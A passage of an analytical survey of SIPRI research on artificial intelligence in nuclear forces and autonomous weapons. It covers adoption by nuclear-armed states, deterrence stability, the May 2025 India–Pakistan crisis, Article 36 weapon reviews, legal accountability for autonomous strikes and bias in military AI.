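The United States was developing the B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons and would reportedly be able to fly without a crew. The US Air Force had earlier doubted that uncrewed aircraft would be suitable for nuclear strikes, even with new safeguards. Boulanin and colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that the United States was considering autonomous aircraft for this purpose. China's DF-ZF glide vehicle would in practice fly autonomously, as other missiles already do after launch.

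### Missions outside nuclear forces

Many of the uses that Boulanin and colleagues describe do not involve nuclear warheads. Better guidance and target recognition could help conventional aircraft and missiles penetrate an enemy's defences. Missile and air defences could use machine learning to distinguish a strategic bomber from an airliner, though the software might still mistake an unusual civilian aircraft for a threat. Groups of drones could act as decoys or flying mines.

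In cyber operations, the same methods can help defenders spot unknown malware or suspicious network activity and help attackers look for undiscovered flaws, including flaws in an adversary's nuclear command system. American officials use the phrase "left of launch" for ways of defeating a missile before it takes off, including cyberattacks. In electronic warfare, machine learning could similarly help a radar cope with an unfamiliar jamming signal or help the enemy design that signal.

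Robots can guard nuclear weapons on long patrols without the boredom that affects human guards, and Russia had already included armed and unarmed robots in the formations that protect its mobile Yars missiles. An armed robot that mistakes someone for an intruder could kill them, but it has no direct influence on a decision to launch.

### What the eight states had adopted by 2020

Boulanin and colleagues drew up an adoption table for each state, with entries for early warning, command and control, delivery and other missions. These are some of their findings for the P5:

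| State | Deployed or in production | In research or testing | Command and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Aegis missile defence; Orca underwater drone | Project Maven for analysing drone video; Perdix drone swarm; Sea Hunter vessel for tracking submarines | Deep Green decision support and nuclear stockpile management, both in research |
| Russia | Guidance for hypersonic cruise missiles; Kasatka system for detecting targets; Nerekhta combat robot | Poseidon; Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile; early-warning radar | Perimeter, deployed |
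| United Kingdom | Sea Ceptor air defence; Brimstone missile | SAPIENT system for selecting surveillance data; large underwater drone | Nothing identified |
| France | Artemis infrared system for detecting threats to ships | nEUROn combat drone; long-range underwater and surface vehicle | Control of drones flying with crewed aircraft, in research |
| China | DF-ZF glide vehicle | Long-range radar; HSU-001 underwater drone | Joint operations system based on a study of Deep Green, in production |

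The tables by Boulanin and colleagues are better evidence of automation in and around nuclear-armed forces than of machine learning inside nuclear command. They include a lot of equipment that does not belong to a nuclear force. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, but the British table includes Brimstone, a conventional missile. It also lists the commercial cyber-defence product Darktrace as deployed, although, according to a note, no one knows whether the armed forces use it. The entry for French cyber operations repeats the description of an American competition word for word, apparently because of an editing mistake. The tables also count Perimeter as AI, although it follows fixed conditions.

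The United States was the most advanced and the most open. But its deployed systems relied on older, hand-written software, and it had trouble turning demonstrations into equipment that forces would accept as safe and reliable. It planned to spend an estimated $494 billion on operating and modernising its nuclear arsenal between 2019 and 2028, but published nothing on the full role of AI in that programme. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review mentioned the subject only briefly, in a reference to Poseidon.

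Russian claims were harder to check. When the upgraded Tu-22M3M bomber appeared in 2018, the commander of long-range aviation announced, "This plane has artificial intelligence". No available source showed what the software did. Russian developers had only recently begun to explore machine learning, and expected to use it first on satellite images and early-warning data. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that machine learning was still separate from Russia's nuclear command and delivery systems.

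Chinese military and technical writers worried that China's early-warning systems would miss an incoming attack. Boulanin and colleagues thought this worry could push China towards more automation in command and control.

Britain and France said little about AI in their nuclear forces. Florence Parly, the French armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France could not risk missing the change in technology, but her government considered AI too immature for critical military systems. Britain's choices would probably depend on American ones, because its Trident programme relies heavily on the United States.

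India set up separate civilian and military task forces on AI. Both reported in 2018, but India did not publish the military report in full. Pakistan had a presidential initiative on AI and computing. For North Korea, Boulanin and colleagues could list universities that studied AI. University courses are weak evidence of military use, and relying on such evidence shows how little the researchers knew about what software any of these forces ran.

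### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders still have little evidence about AI inside nuclear forces. In their 2025 paper on governance, Su, Wan and colleagues discussed possible uses of AI in nuclear command but did not list working systems. Poseidon's progress is easier to follow because Russia publicizes it. In October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had tested the vehicle with its reactor running. Outsiders cannot learn from a reactor test how Poseidon chooses its route or whether anyone could stop it after launch.

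## SIPRI's regional studies, 2019–2020: how AI could upset nuclear stability

Software could be used in most parts of a nuclear force. SIPRI's three volumes of regional essays, published between May 2019 and April 2020, examined whether this would make nuclear war more likely. The contributors gave their own views, not those of their governments. They argued from history, published doctrine and states' incentives, since no one has observed AI in use during a nuclear crisis.

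### Europe, Russia and the United States

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that a state that doubts its second-strike capability has the most to gain from automation, because machines might let it react before an attack destroyed its forces or killed its leaders. A more confident state can keep people in charge. He compared remarks by two generals. Robin Rand, head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on the B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. Anatoly Zhikharev, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, had said in 2012 that Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber by the 2040s. The contrast fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since air forces also want drones for their range and endurance.

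Horowitz thought the greatest danger lay in conventional war. Armed forces that use AI might fight faster than people can follow and defeat an enemy just as quickly. An enemy unsure of its second strike might authorize officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, adopt launch on warning or, in the worst case, which he considered unlikely, fire first. He acknowledged that hypersonic missiles could create the same pressure, because it comes from the speed of war and not from autonomy itself.

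John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who looked at the cold war, compared a nuclear command system to a dumb-bell. One weight detects an attack and the other launches a response, and both are highly automated. The bar between them is the stage at which people assess the warning and decide what to do. Good software could lengthen the bar by giving them more time, but could shorten it if the program that detects an attack also interprets the attack and recommends a reply. Borrie argued that the weights should never touch. He drew on scholars of industrial and nuclear accidents, who had warned that hidden links between parts of a complex system can turn a small fault into a catastrophe.

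Keeping people involved in the decision is not always enough. During the false alarm of June 1980, American officers telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 2.26 a.m. to report 220 incoming missiles. Minutes later they called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell the president when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Borrie thought this showed that trained officers may keep following a procedure when they should doubt the machine. He wondered whether people who grew up with reliable smartphones would be as sceptical as Petrov.

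Two contributors to the same volume disagreed about whether the Soviet Dead Hand was fully automatic. Borrie thought it was not, but added that the officers in its bunker, trained to follow a checklist, might be little more than parts of the machine. Topychkanov called the system fully automated and reported that Russia had decided in 2011 to reactivate it.

Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy was more concerned with what states believe about each other. He argued that AI could upset deterrence even if it didn't work well, because a government that thinks a rival can find its submarines may take dangerous precautions. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at Bundeswehr University Munich, gave the example of Sea Hunter, the American drone vessel built to follow submarines. He noted that experts were still arguing over whether new sensors would make the oceans "transparent",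 and he did not expect any single system to upset the nuclear order. But he agreed that the mere suspicion that submarines could be found would increase distrust.

Rickli wanted nuclear powers to tell each other clearly what their AI could do. Sauer preferred older measures, such as promises not to use nuclear weapons first and lower alert levels, which would give leaders time whatever the technology. Sauer's measures have a practical advantage. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show how good a rival's software is, so even an honest state could have trouble proving its statements about AI.

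### East Asia and the fear of missing an attack

China and North Korea have far smaller nuclear forces than the United States, so the second volume discussed AI from the position of weaker states. In her introduction, Saalman described a widespread view of AI as "the ultimate equalizer", which a weaker state could use to strengthen its forces. The same states also feared that AI would increase stronger states' lead.

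Some East Asian experts valued machines because they would apply objective criteria and avoid human error, which is almost the reverse of the lesson Western writers draw from Petrov. Saalman pointed out that designers may build their own assumptions about an enemy into the software. She gave the example of the American belief that Russia plans to use a nuclear weapon early in a war to frighten its opponents into stopping. That belief seems to have influenced the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which called for new low-yield weapons, while China was planning against a disarming American strike. A program trained on either side's assumptions would produce results that reflect them but look like objective analysis.

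Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, classified the effects of AI under five headings, including what it adds to nuclear and conventional weapons, the risky behaviour it could encourage and the anxiety it could cause in a rival. Two other contributors, Hwang and Kim, examined the radioactive contamination that would follow if the reactor driving an autonomous weapon exploded, which could happen even in peacetime.

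Saalman had already explained the Chinese concern in a 2018 article, *Fear of False Negatives*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. American discussions of automated warning focus on false positives. She found that Chinese specialists worried more about false negatives, because a fast and precise American strike might destroy China's forces before anyone noticed it. They were thinking of Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons.

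A simple calculation shows why the two countries might respond differently to the same alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *F* the cost of launching on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of waiting when the attack is real. Launching has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a government considers a mistaken launch nine times as bad as losing its forces without replying. It would launch if it was more than 90 per cent sure it was under attack. A government with submarines that would survive the attack loses much less by waiting, so it might consider a mistaken launch 99 times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack. It would then launch only if it was more than 99 per cent sure. In the earlier example of a single sensor in a severe crisis, a warning meant a 91 per cent chance of attack, which is enough for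 the first government but not for the second. Leaders would not do this sum in a crisis, and the harms have no agreed units. But the example shows how AI that helps one side find the other's launchers could make the other side quicker to fire, even if neither side's warning system changed.

### China and launch on warning

China traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. The US Department of Defense reported in 2024 that China was working towards a launch-on-warning posture called "early warning counterstrike". It cited new early-warning satellites and radars, several hundred missile silos, and exercises that it said dated back to 2017. China has not confirmed such a change, and the US military has its own reasons to emphasise the threat.

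China could argue that the posture was consistent with its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, since it would fire only after an enemy had launched. But if China fired in response to a false alarm, it would unintentionally be the first to use them.

This change doesn't require machine learning, since the United States and the Soviet Union adopted the same posture decades ago without it. AI could matter later if China used it in early warning or if it helped the United States search for China's mobile launchers. In 2025 Su, Wan and colleagues listed launch on warning, launch under attack and more varied nuclear forces among the ways a state might respond if it feared for its deterrent. They described this as a general possibility, not as an explanation of Chinese policy.

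### India, Pakistan and a third rival

India raised the subject in 1988, ten years before the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998, when its minister K. N. Singh told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated". Topychkanov cites the speech in his introduction to the third volume. He also explains why Indian writers often dislike the phrase "South Asia" in this context. Pakistan's nuclear doctrine is directed at India, but India also has to deter China. A system that India buys to counter China may therefore look to Pakistan like a threat, and a balance between two of these states cannot ensure stability among all three.

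The military task force of 2018 had recommended that India become a significant power in military AI, including in the nuclear field. But Kritika Roy, of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, thought that India's cautious procurement would delay the use of machine learning in critical systems for many years. She compared autonomous weapons to the trading programs whose unexpected interactions on 6 May 2010 briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the American stock market.

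Roy distinguished offensive from defensive uses. Autonomous offensive weapons might convince an opponent to strike first, while autonomous interceptors could stop missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. The distinction works better for a ship defending itself than for a nuclear power defending its territory. By Borrie's account, Soviet leaders built the Dead Hand partly because they feared that American missile defences would stop any Soviet missiles that survived a first strike. Pakistan could have the same fear about Indian interceptors.

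Saima Aman Sial, of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, thought AI could help stability by improving early warning and each side's knowledge of the other's movements. But she also saw it strengthening doctrines of pre-emption, in which a state attacks because it believes an enemy is about to, and on balance she was worried about machine learning in nuclear systems. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, argued that swarms of drones carrying new explosives could eventually do damage comparable to a nuclear strike, without the radiation.

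The two Sri Lankan contributors disagreed about what to do. Kumaraguru, a law lecturer in Colombo who coordinated the national branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Meegoda, a researcher at a Colombo think tank, favoured confidence-building measures, including nuclear risk reduction centres and an agreement on incidents at sea. These would be easier to negotiate because neither India nor Pakistan would have to give up a weapon. However, they depend on officials using them when relations are at their worst.

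Even so, the contributors were not persuaded that AI would cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, partly because India and Pakistan had so few military applications of AI. Most did think it could affect stability if the two countries used it in their nuclear forces.

### The findings of the 2020 report

Boulanin and colleagues concluded in June 2020 that the effect of AI depends on who has it. A dominant state that used AI to strengthen its nuclear forces could undermine a weaker rival's deterrent, while the weaker state could restore some balance by using AI to improve its own forces. In the earlier two-country example, B would gain a decisive advantage if software helped it find the last few of A's 100 warheads, but would lose that advantage if software helped A hide them.

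A weaker state that uses AI to improve its nuclear forces might gain security by hiding its launchers better or giving its leaders more reliable warnings. It might also try to gain security by automating its response, which could deter an attack but make an accidental war more likely. The weaker state may not be the one that benefits most from AI, because AI also needs data, sensors and computing power, and the United States had the most advanced programme in SIPRI's own survey.

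Boulanin and colleagues accepted Rickli's point about perception and extended it to unfinished technology. A state might see a rival investing in AI, even outside nuclear forces, and decide that its own second-strike forces would be vulnerable in ten years. It could then build more missiles or raise its alert level now, and the missiles would remain even if the rival's program later failed.

SIPRI's researchers did not expect AI by itself to start a nuclear war. AI could fail or be misused, but several other conditions would have to be present at the same time, such as high political tension, poor communication and unclear signals about each side's intentions. The researchers considered these conditions at least as important as the technology. They based this judgement on the AI and politics of 2020 and offered it as informed speculation.

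Their recommendations fell into four groups:

- **Awareness.** Officials, companies and civil society should learn what AI can realistically do in a nuclear force.
- **Transparency and confidence-building.** Nuclear-armed states should tell each other enough about their use of AI to reduce misunderstandings.
- **Cooperation.** States should work together on basic problems of AI safety and security, and on using AI for arms control.
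- **Limits.** They should discuss and agree on specific restrictions on AI in nuclear forces.

The essays contain more concrete proposals. Kaspersen and King, two United Nations disarmament officials writing in a personal capacity, suggested that states make a political commitment not to interfere with each other's command systems. They also thought machine learning could help inspectors detect nuclear tests or illegal purchases of weapons materials. Borrie wanted regular meetings between armed forces about the automation in their warning systems.

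Limits would be the hardest to achieve. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that conditions for arms control talks had deteriorated badly, and the United States had withdrawn in August 2019 from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. A ban on AI in launch decisions would also be difficult to verify, for the same reason that the openness Rickli discusses is difficult to prove.

### Thirty to 45 seconds in May 2025

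India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 10 May Indian missiles struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

In a television interview that July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. India and Russia developed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India presents as a conventional weapon. Sanaullah was a political adviser, not an officer in the warning system. His government had recently nominated Donald Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to end the fighting, so it had an interest in stressing how dangerous the conflict had been.

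A figure of 30 to 45 seconds is physically possible. BrahMos flies at up to about 2.8 times the speed of sound, or about 950 metres a second near the ground, so it would cover about 29 to 43 kilometres in that time. Because the earth curves, a radar 20 metres above flat ground can detect a missile flying at 15 metres from only about 34 kilometres away. If the missile came in that low, operators relying on such a radar would have had about 36 seconds. If other sensors had tracked it from a launch point 300 kilometres away, the operators would have had more than five minutes. Pakistan did not retaliate when India accidentally fired a BrahMos into its territory in March 2022. The Pakistani military said it had tracked the missile there for nearly four minutes.

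The warning is short because of the missile's engine, its flight path and how close the two countries are, not because of AI. Better software could not have answered the question Sanaullah described, because radar does not show what is inside a warhead. A program could estimate the answer from the launch site or the political situation, but so could an officer, using the same evidence.

It is also unclear what Pakistan could have decided in that time. Analysts generally believe it keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, and the incoming missile's impact would have resolved the uncertainty within a minute. An error in those seconds would be most dangerous for a state that had its weapons ready and planned to fire before impact, which is why launch on warning would be so risky between neighbours.

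The episode therefore supports Horowitz's argument about speed and SIPRI's emphasis on geography, but it is not an example of AI destabilising deterrence. Autonomy played a part in the wider fighting. Pakistan said it had shot down Indian Harop loitering weapons, although the public record does not establish whether operators chose the targets. Deepfakes also circulated on social media. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, argues that AI in the two countries' conventional forces does not run nuclear launch systems but is already changing how a conflict could escalate, by speeding up weapons and leaving less time for decisions. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, identifies four ways AI could destabilise deterrence, beginning with fears about second-strike forces. The May 2025 fighting illustrates the time pressure that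 worries Khan, but offers little evidence about the loss of a second strike.

### Whether deterrence will survive AI as it survived earlier weapons

Sceptics can point out that deterrence has outlasted many technologies that seemed to threaten it. Missiles with several warheads, accurate guidance, missile defence and better submarine detection all raised fears of a disarming first strike. In each case the threatened side found a response, such as quieter submarines, mobile launchers or more warheads. AI can also help the side hiding its weapons, by designing decoys or planning the movements of its launchers. In the first volume Boulanin concluded that AI was not yet a game changer, partly because no system could yet credibly threaten a state's ability to launch a second strike.

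SIPRI could reply that deterrence survived, but at great risk and perhaps with some luck. The United States never built the shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983, but Soviet fear of it contributed to the Dead Hand, which outlasted the plan. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened while deterrence was supposedly working. Today's rivalries also involve more states, some with smaller forces and much shorter missile flight times.

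This reply is more convincing about arms races than about war. The cold war shows that feared technologies can lead states to build more weapons and adopt riskier postures, but because the superpowers never went to war, it cannot show how close they came. Chernavskikh and Palayer were still asking in 2025 whether military AI creates new risks or makes old ones worse. China's move towards launch on warning could become the best test of the argument, but American missiles, interceptors and conventional precision weapons are enough to explain the move without AI.

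## SIPRI on law, accountability and bias in military AI

SIPRI's nuclear project dealt mainly with what AI might lead governments to do in a crisis. Over the same years, several of the same researchers studied what the law requires of people who use autonomous conventional weapons, writing mostly for the Geneva talks on those weapons. Researchers and governments later applied some of these ideas, above all human control, to nuclear forces.

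International humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. The rule of distinction allows armed forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires planners and attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying a target and cancelling an attack when circumstances change.

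### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article also covers "means and methods of warfare", so some equipment needs a review even though it cannot harm anyone by itself. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, gives the example of a surveillance system that processes information for targeting.

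Lawyers usually begin by checking whether a treaty or customary rule already bans or restricts the weapon, as a treaty does for blinding lasers. If none does, they apply the general rules against unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons and severe, lasting damage to the environment. Where no rule fits, they turn to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree on whether the clause is a real test for new weapons or only a guide to how the law should develop.

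Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the results. In 2015 only 12 to 15 of the 174 states that had joined the protocol were known to have a review procedure, according to a SIPRI finding quoted by IMI (2015), a German group critical of military policy. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries, including Britain and the United States. It relies on governments' answers to a questionnaire, which show how officials describe their reviews but not how often a review stops a weapon.

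### Why learning software is hard to review

Most of the rules depend on context, so reviewers have to consider where armed forces will use a weapon. This is manageable for a rifle because its effects vary within known limits. An autonomous weapon's effects also depend on how its software responds to surroundings the reviewers may not have foreseen.

Testing can reduce the uncertainty, but it takes a great many tests to show that errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer wants 95 per cent confidence that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 attacks. If *n* is the number of independent tests, all without a mistake, the reviewer needs

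(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000

The tests must also resemble the wartime conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. Boulanin saw the cost of such testing as a strong reason for states to share information about their reviews. But states also have a reason to keep test records secret, because an enemy could use them to learn when the weapon fails.

Software also changes after lawyers have approved it. Boulanin notes that any modification that might affect a weapon's capability or effects should generally trigger a new review. That rule is much harder to follow for a program that a supplier updates every month, or one that keeps learning in the field without anyone deciding on each change, than for an aircraft that gets a new bomb rack every few years.

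Armed forces could freeze the software before deployment, which keeps the approval valid but stops the weapon from learning further. They could instead repeat the review in the field, though the weapon might then change and operate before anyone checks it. Reviewers can also attach conditions, such as use only at sea, and commanders can write these into their rules of engagement.

### The SIPRI–ICRC study of 2020

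A review happens before a weapon enters service, but the law also requires judgements during each attack. In June 2019 SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, held a workshop in Stockholm on how people could still make those judgements. Experts worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) drew on the workshop and further research.

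SIPRI's legal analysis starts from the fact that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who switches it on doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This makes the law harder to follow in several ways. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage requires judgement because they have no common unit, but the weapon works only with sensor data. A target can also stop being lawful after the weapon is switched on, for example when soldiers leave a house they were using. Attackers can limit a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee them.

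Boulanin and colleagues consider that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers everything in the area that matches its target profile. Another view is that the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the attack begins at activation, a commander who sends out a weapon for ten hours must be able to judge all ten hours in advance.

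The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether better technology could solve these problems. Some thought a sufficiently sophisticated weapon would need less control by its user during an attack. Others thought the law requires human judgement however good the machine is. Both groups accepted three kinds of control as a minimum:

| Control over | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's parameters | Attacking only missiles or warships; limits on time and area; a self-destruct function | A target can lose its military status without looking any different |
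| The environment | Exclusion zones at sea; fences and warnings on land | Hard to enforce in towns |
| Human–machine interaction | A supervisor who can veto or cancel; training | Supervisors get tired, and an enemy can jam the link |

These measures can partly compensate for each other. When people are too slow to judge each target, as with Phalanx, stricter limits on the targets and the area must compensate. A weapon aimed at people would probably need human supervision in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Whatever the combination, users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and must exercise their own judgement and intent.

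Supervising an autonomous system can also take more people than the autonomy saves. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. A single drone with a camera and a weapon would need four people.

Some people object to autonomous weapons because no person decides on each particular death, and a more accurate machine would not change that. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, said that letting machines decide when to use force against humans would "reduce those humans to objects". People who judge weapons by their results would instead ask whether the machine harms fewer civilians than soldiers do.

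The study sets no figures for how long a weapon may operate or how large an area it may cover. Boulanin and colleagues reasonably found that no single combination of controls would suit every situation, but this means two governments could accept the framework and still disagree about any particular weapon. In its own position paper, ICRC (2021) went further and called for new binding rules, including bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed to attack people.

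### Who answers for an unlawful strike

SIPRI published three more legal reports between 2021 and 2023. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, aimed to help states identify the limits the law already contains. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, addressed how humans would be held responsible for violations. Everyone in the Geneva debate agreed that a machine could not be, but few had examined how a human would. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in March 2023 after another workshop, maps what states agree on and what remains unclear. It uses an invented case to show how the rules on state and individual responsibility work.

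A commander sends a loitering weapon to destroy armoured vehicles in a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for two hours. His intelligence officers have told him the civilians have left. After an hour, some villagers return on tractors, and a surveillance drone films them. The officer supervising the weapon has the footage on his screen but doesn't cancel the attack. The weapon mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills eight people.

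The violation is the failure to cancel the strike once it became apparent that the weapon was likely to hit civilians. The mistake alone does not make the strike unlawful, since the law allows for honest and reasonable errors.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation, and no one has to prove that a particular soldier meant to kill civilians. This applies even if the weapon chose the target, because soldiers launched it. The state may also have broken Article 36 if nobody tested the software on farm vehicles. In practice, though, the victims may have no court to go to, and the state holds the weapon's records.

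The supervising officer commits a war crime only if he has a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court punishes intentional attacks on civilians. If he understood what the film showed and let the attack continue, a prosecutor would have a case. If he missed it, or trusted the weapon to tell a tractor from a tank, he was probably negligent, which is a matter for military discipline. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict for attacks on civilians, so some courts might convict him for knowingly taking the risk.

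The commander is responsible for his choice of weapon, area and duration, but that choice is lawful if his information was reasonable. He can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This liability does not extend to what the weapon does, because a weapon is not legally a subordinate. It also does not apply if a subordinate officer was merely careless, because the officer committed no crime.

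The developer may have trained the software on too few pictures of tractors, perhaps years before the war. The International Criminal Court can convict a person of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, which would exclude almost any engineer. A civil claim is more plausible, though national law often protects military suppliers.

The state could therefore be responsible even though no individual was guilty of a crime. The same thing happens when a pilot bombs the wrong building by mistake, so autonomy did not create the problem. But it spreads the decision over more people, each of whom can blame someone else. Armed forces could reduce this by giving one person the duty to monitor the area and keeping records of what that person saw.

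### Where bias enters

The tractor in this example is a case of poor training data, which SIPRI treats as one source of bias. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) suggest using "bias" for systematically skewed performance that leads a system to behave in unjustifiably different ways. The qualifier "unjustifiably" is needed because a targeting program should treat tanks and buses differently.

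Blanchard and Bruun sort the sources of bias in military AI into three groups: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. An intelligence archive may consist mostly of records on people from a group the army already suspected. Engineers may collect images in one region and label them by rules that fit only that region. Soldiers may then use the trained program elsewhere, or question its results less when these match their own prejudices.

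*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo (SIPRI, August 2025), examines the legal consequences of bias in autonomous weapons and in decision-support systems for targeting. It draws on a February 2025 workshop whose participants, according to SIPRI, included people from governments, the ICRC, OpenAI and Palantir, an American data-analysis company with military customers. In a summary, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), Bruun and Bo argue that bias takes more complex and subtle forms than the policy debate suggests.

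An invented example shows why bias can be hard to see. A program that looks for armed men wrongly flags 1 per cent of unarmed men in the lowlands, where engineers collected most of the data, and 5 per cent in the highlands, where farmers carry long tools. If the testers used equal numbers of unarmed men from both regions, they would report an error rate of 3 per cent. A commander in the highlands would then expect 30 false identifications for every 1,000 unarmed men and get 50.

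Bias directly affects distinction because the program presents more civilians as targets. It can also distort proportionality when software that estimates how many civilians are near a target misses people in unfamiliar clothing. The commander then weighs the military advantage against too low a figure, and the decision appears lawful.

Bruun and Bo stress precautions most, which makes sense because planners can act on a known bias before anyone fires. They can check each identification against another source, keep the program out of the highlands or choose a different weapon. A biased program is not automatically illegal, but an army that knew about the bias, or could easily have found it by testing, will struggle to show that it did everything feasible.

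Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, responded to the report at a United Nations event in October 2025. Acheson (2025) found it helpful but emphasised in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* that AI amplifies human bias as well as reproducing it. This is plausible, since an officer's prejudice affects his own decisions, while a program repeats the same error in every unit that uses it. But testers can measure a program's error and engineers may be able to correct it, which is harder to do with an officer's prejudice.

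### Decision support and procurement

In June 2025 SIPRI published Alexander Blanchard and Bruun's comparison of autonomous weapons and AI-enabled decision-support systems. A decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, and armed forces can use it at many stages of targeting. The Geneva talks deal with autonomous weapons, so much of this software falls outside them.

A human decision makes it easier to assign legal responsibility. If software had recommended the tractor as a target and an officer had approved the strike, investigators would know whose decision to examine. But that officer might have had 30 seconds to decide and no other source of information. Boulanin and colleagues warned in 2020 that if people merely rubber-stamp a machine's choice, the system could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

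Many of these problems are easier to prevent before a government buys the software. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) describe a conflict between the wish to buy AI quickly and the duty to use it responsibly. Armed forces have few staff who understand AI, and some of their suppliers are start-ups with little experience of military contracts.

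Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states adapt their buying procedures to their legal and political commitments, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international forums. A contract could, for example, require the supplier to disclose where its training data came from and to give notice of each update, so that lawyers can decide whether to review the system again. A buyer with little bargaining power, such as a small army buying a finished product, may have to accept the supplier's terms.

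SIPRI presented the findings with Canada's defence department at the Geneva talks in March 2026. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), from the US Military Academy at West Point, also discusses procurement as a way to govern military AI. So far this shows that specialists are interested, but not that contracts have changed.

### States that think existing law is enough

In 2019 the governmental experts in Geneva affirmed 11 guiding principles, including that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines, but they did not agree on whether to write new law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal discussions of the GGE on autonomous weapons consider human control* (2022), states at talks in June 2022 still disagreed on whether rules should be binding or voluntary, and on whether ethics should do more than inform legal analysis.

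The United States, Russia and Britain have at various times opposed a new treaty, arguing that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Supporters of this position say that the rules on distinction and proportionality apply whatever the technology, and that Article 36 should keep unlawful weapons out of service. They argue that a treaty might define the technology badly, soon be out of date, or ban machines that would spare civilians by being more precise than soldiers. They add that a state willing to break the existing rules would probably break new ones too.

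Britain also argued in 2018 that people control a weapon throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack. Boulanin and colleagues agreed that earlier safeguards are necessary but said they cannot replace judgements about a specific attack. A designer cannot know the circumstances of each attack in advance, such as which road villagers will take.

States disagree about what existing law requires, which weakens the argument that it is enough. According to SIPRI's figures, few states were known to carry out even the reviews that Article 36 prescribes. If one government thinks the law allows a weapon to search a populated area for a whole day and another thinks it does not, both can say they comply. SIPRI's researchers therefore asked states to explain how they interpret the present rules and to identify the gaps, but left open whether to fill them with a treaty, standards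 or guidance.

### What carries over to nuclear weapons

Article 36 barely applies to nuclear forces. When Germany joined Additional Protocol I, it declared that the protocol's new rules would apply only to conventional weapons, and Britain and France made similar declarations. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined the protocol. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, but it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

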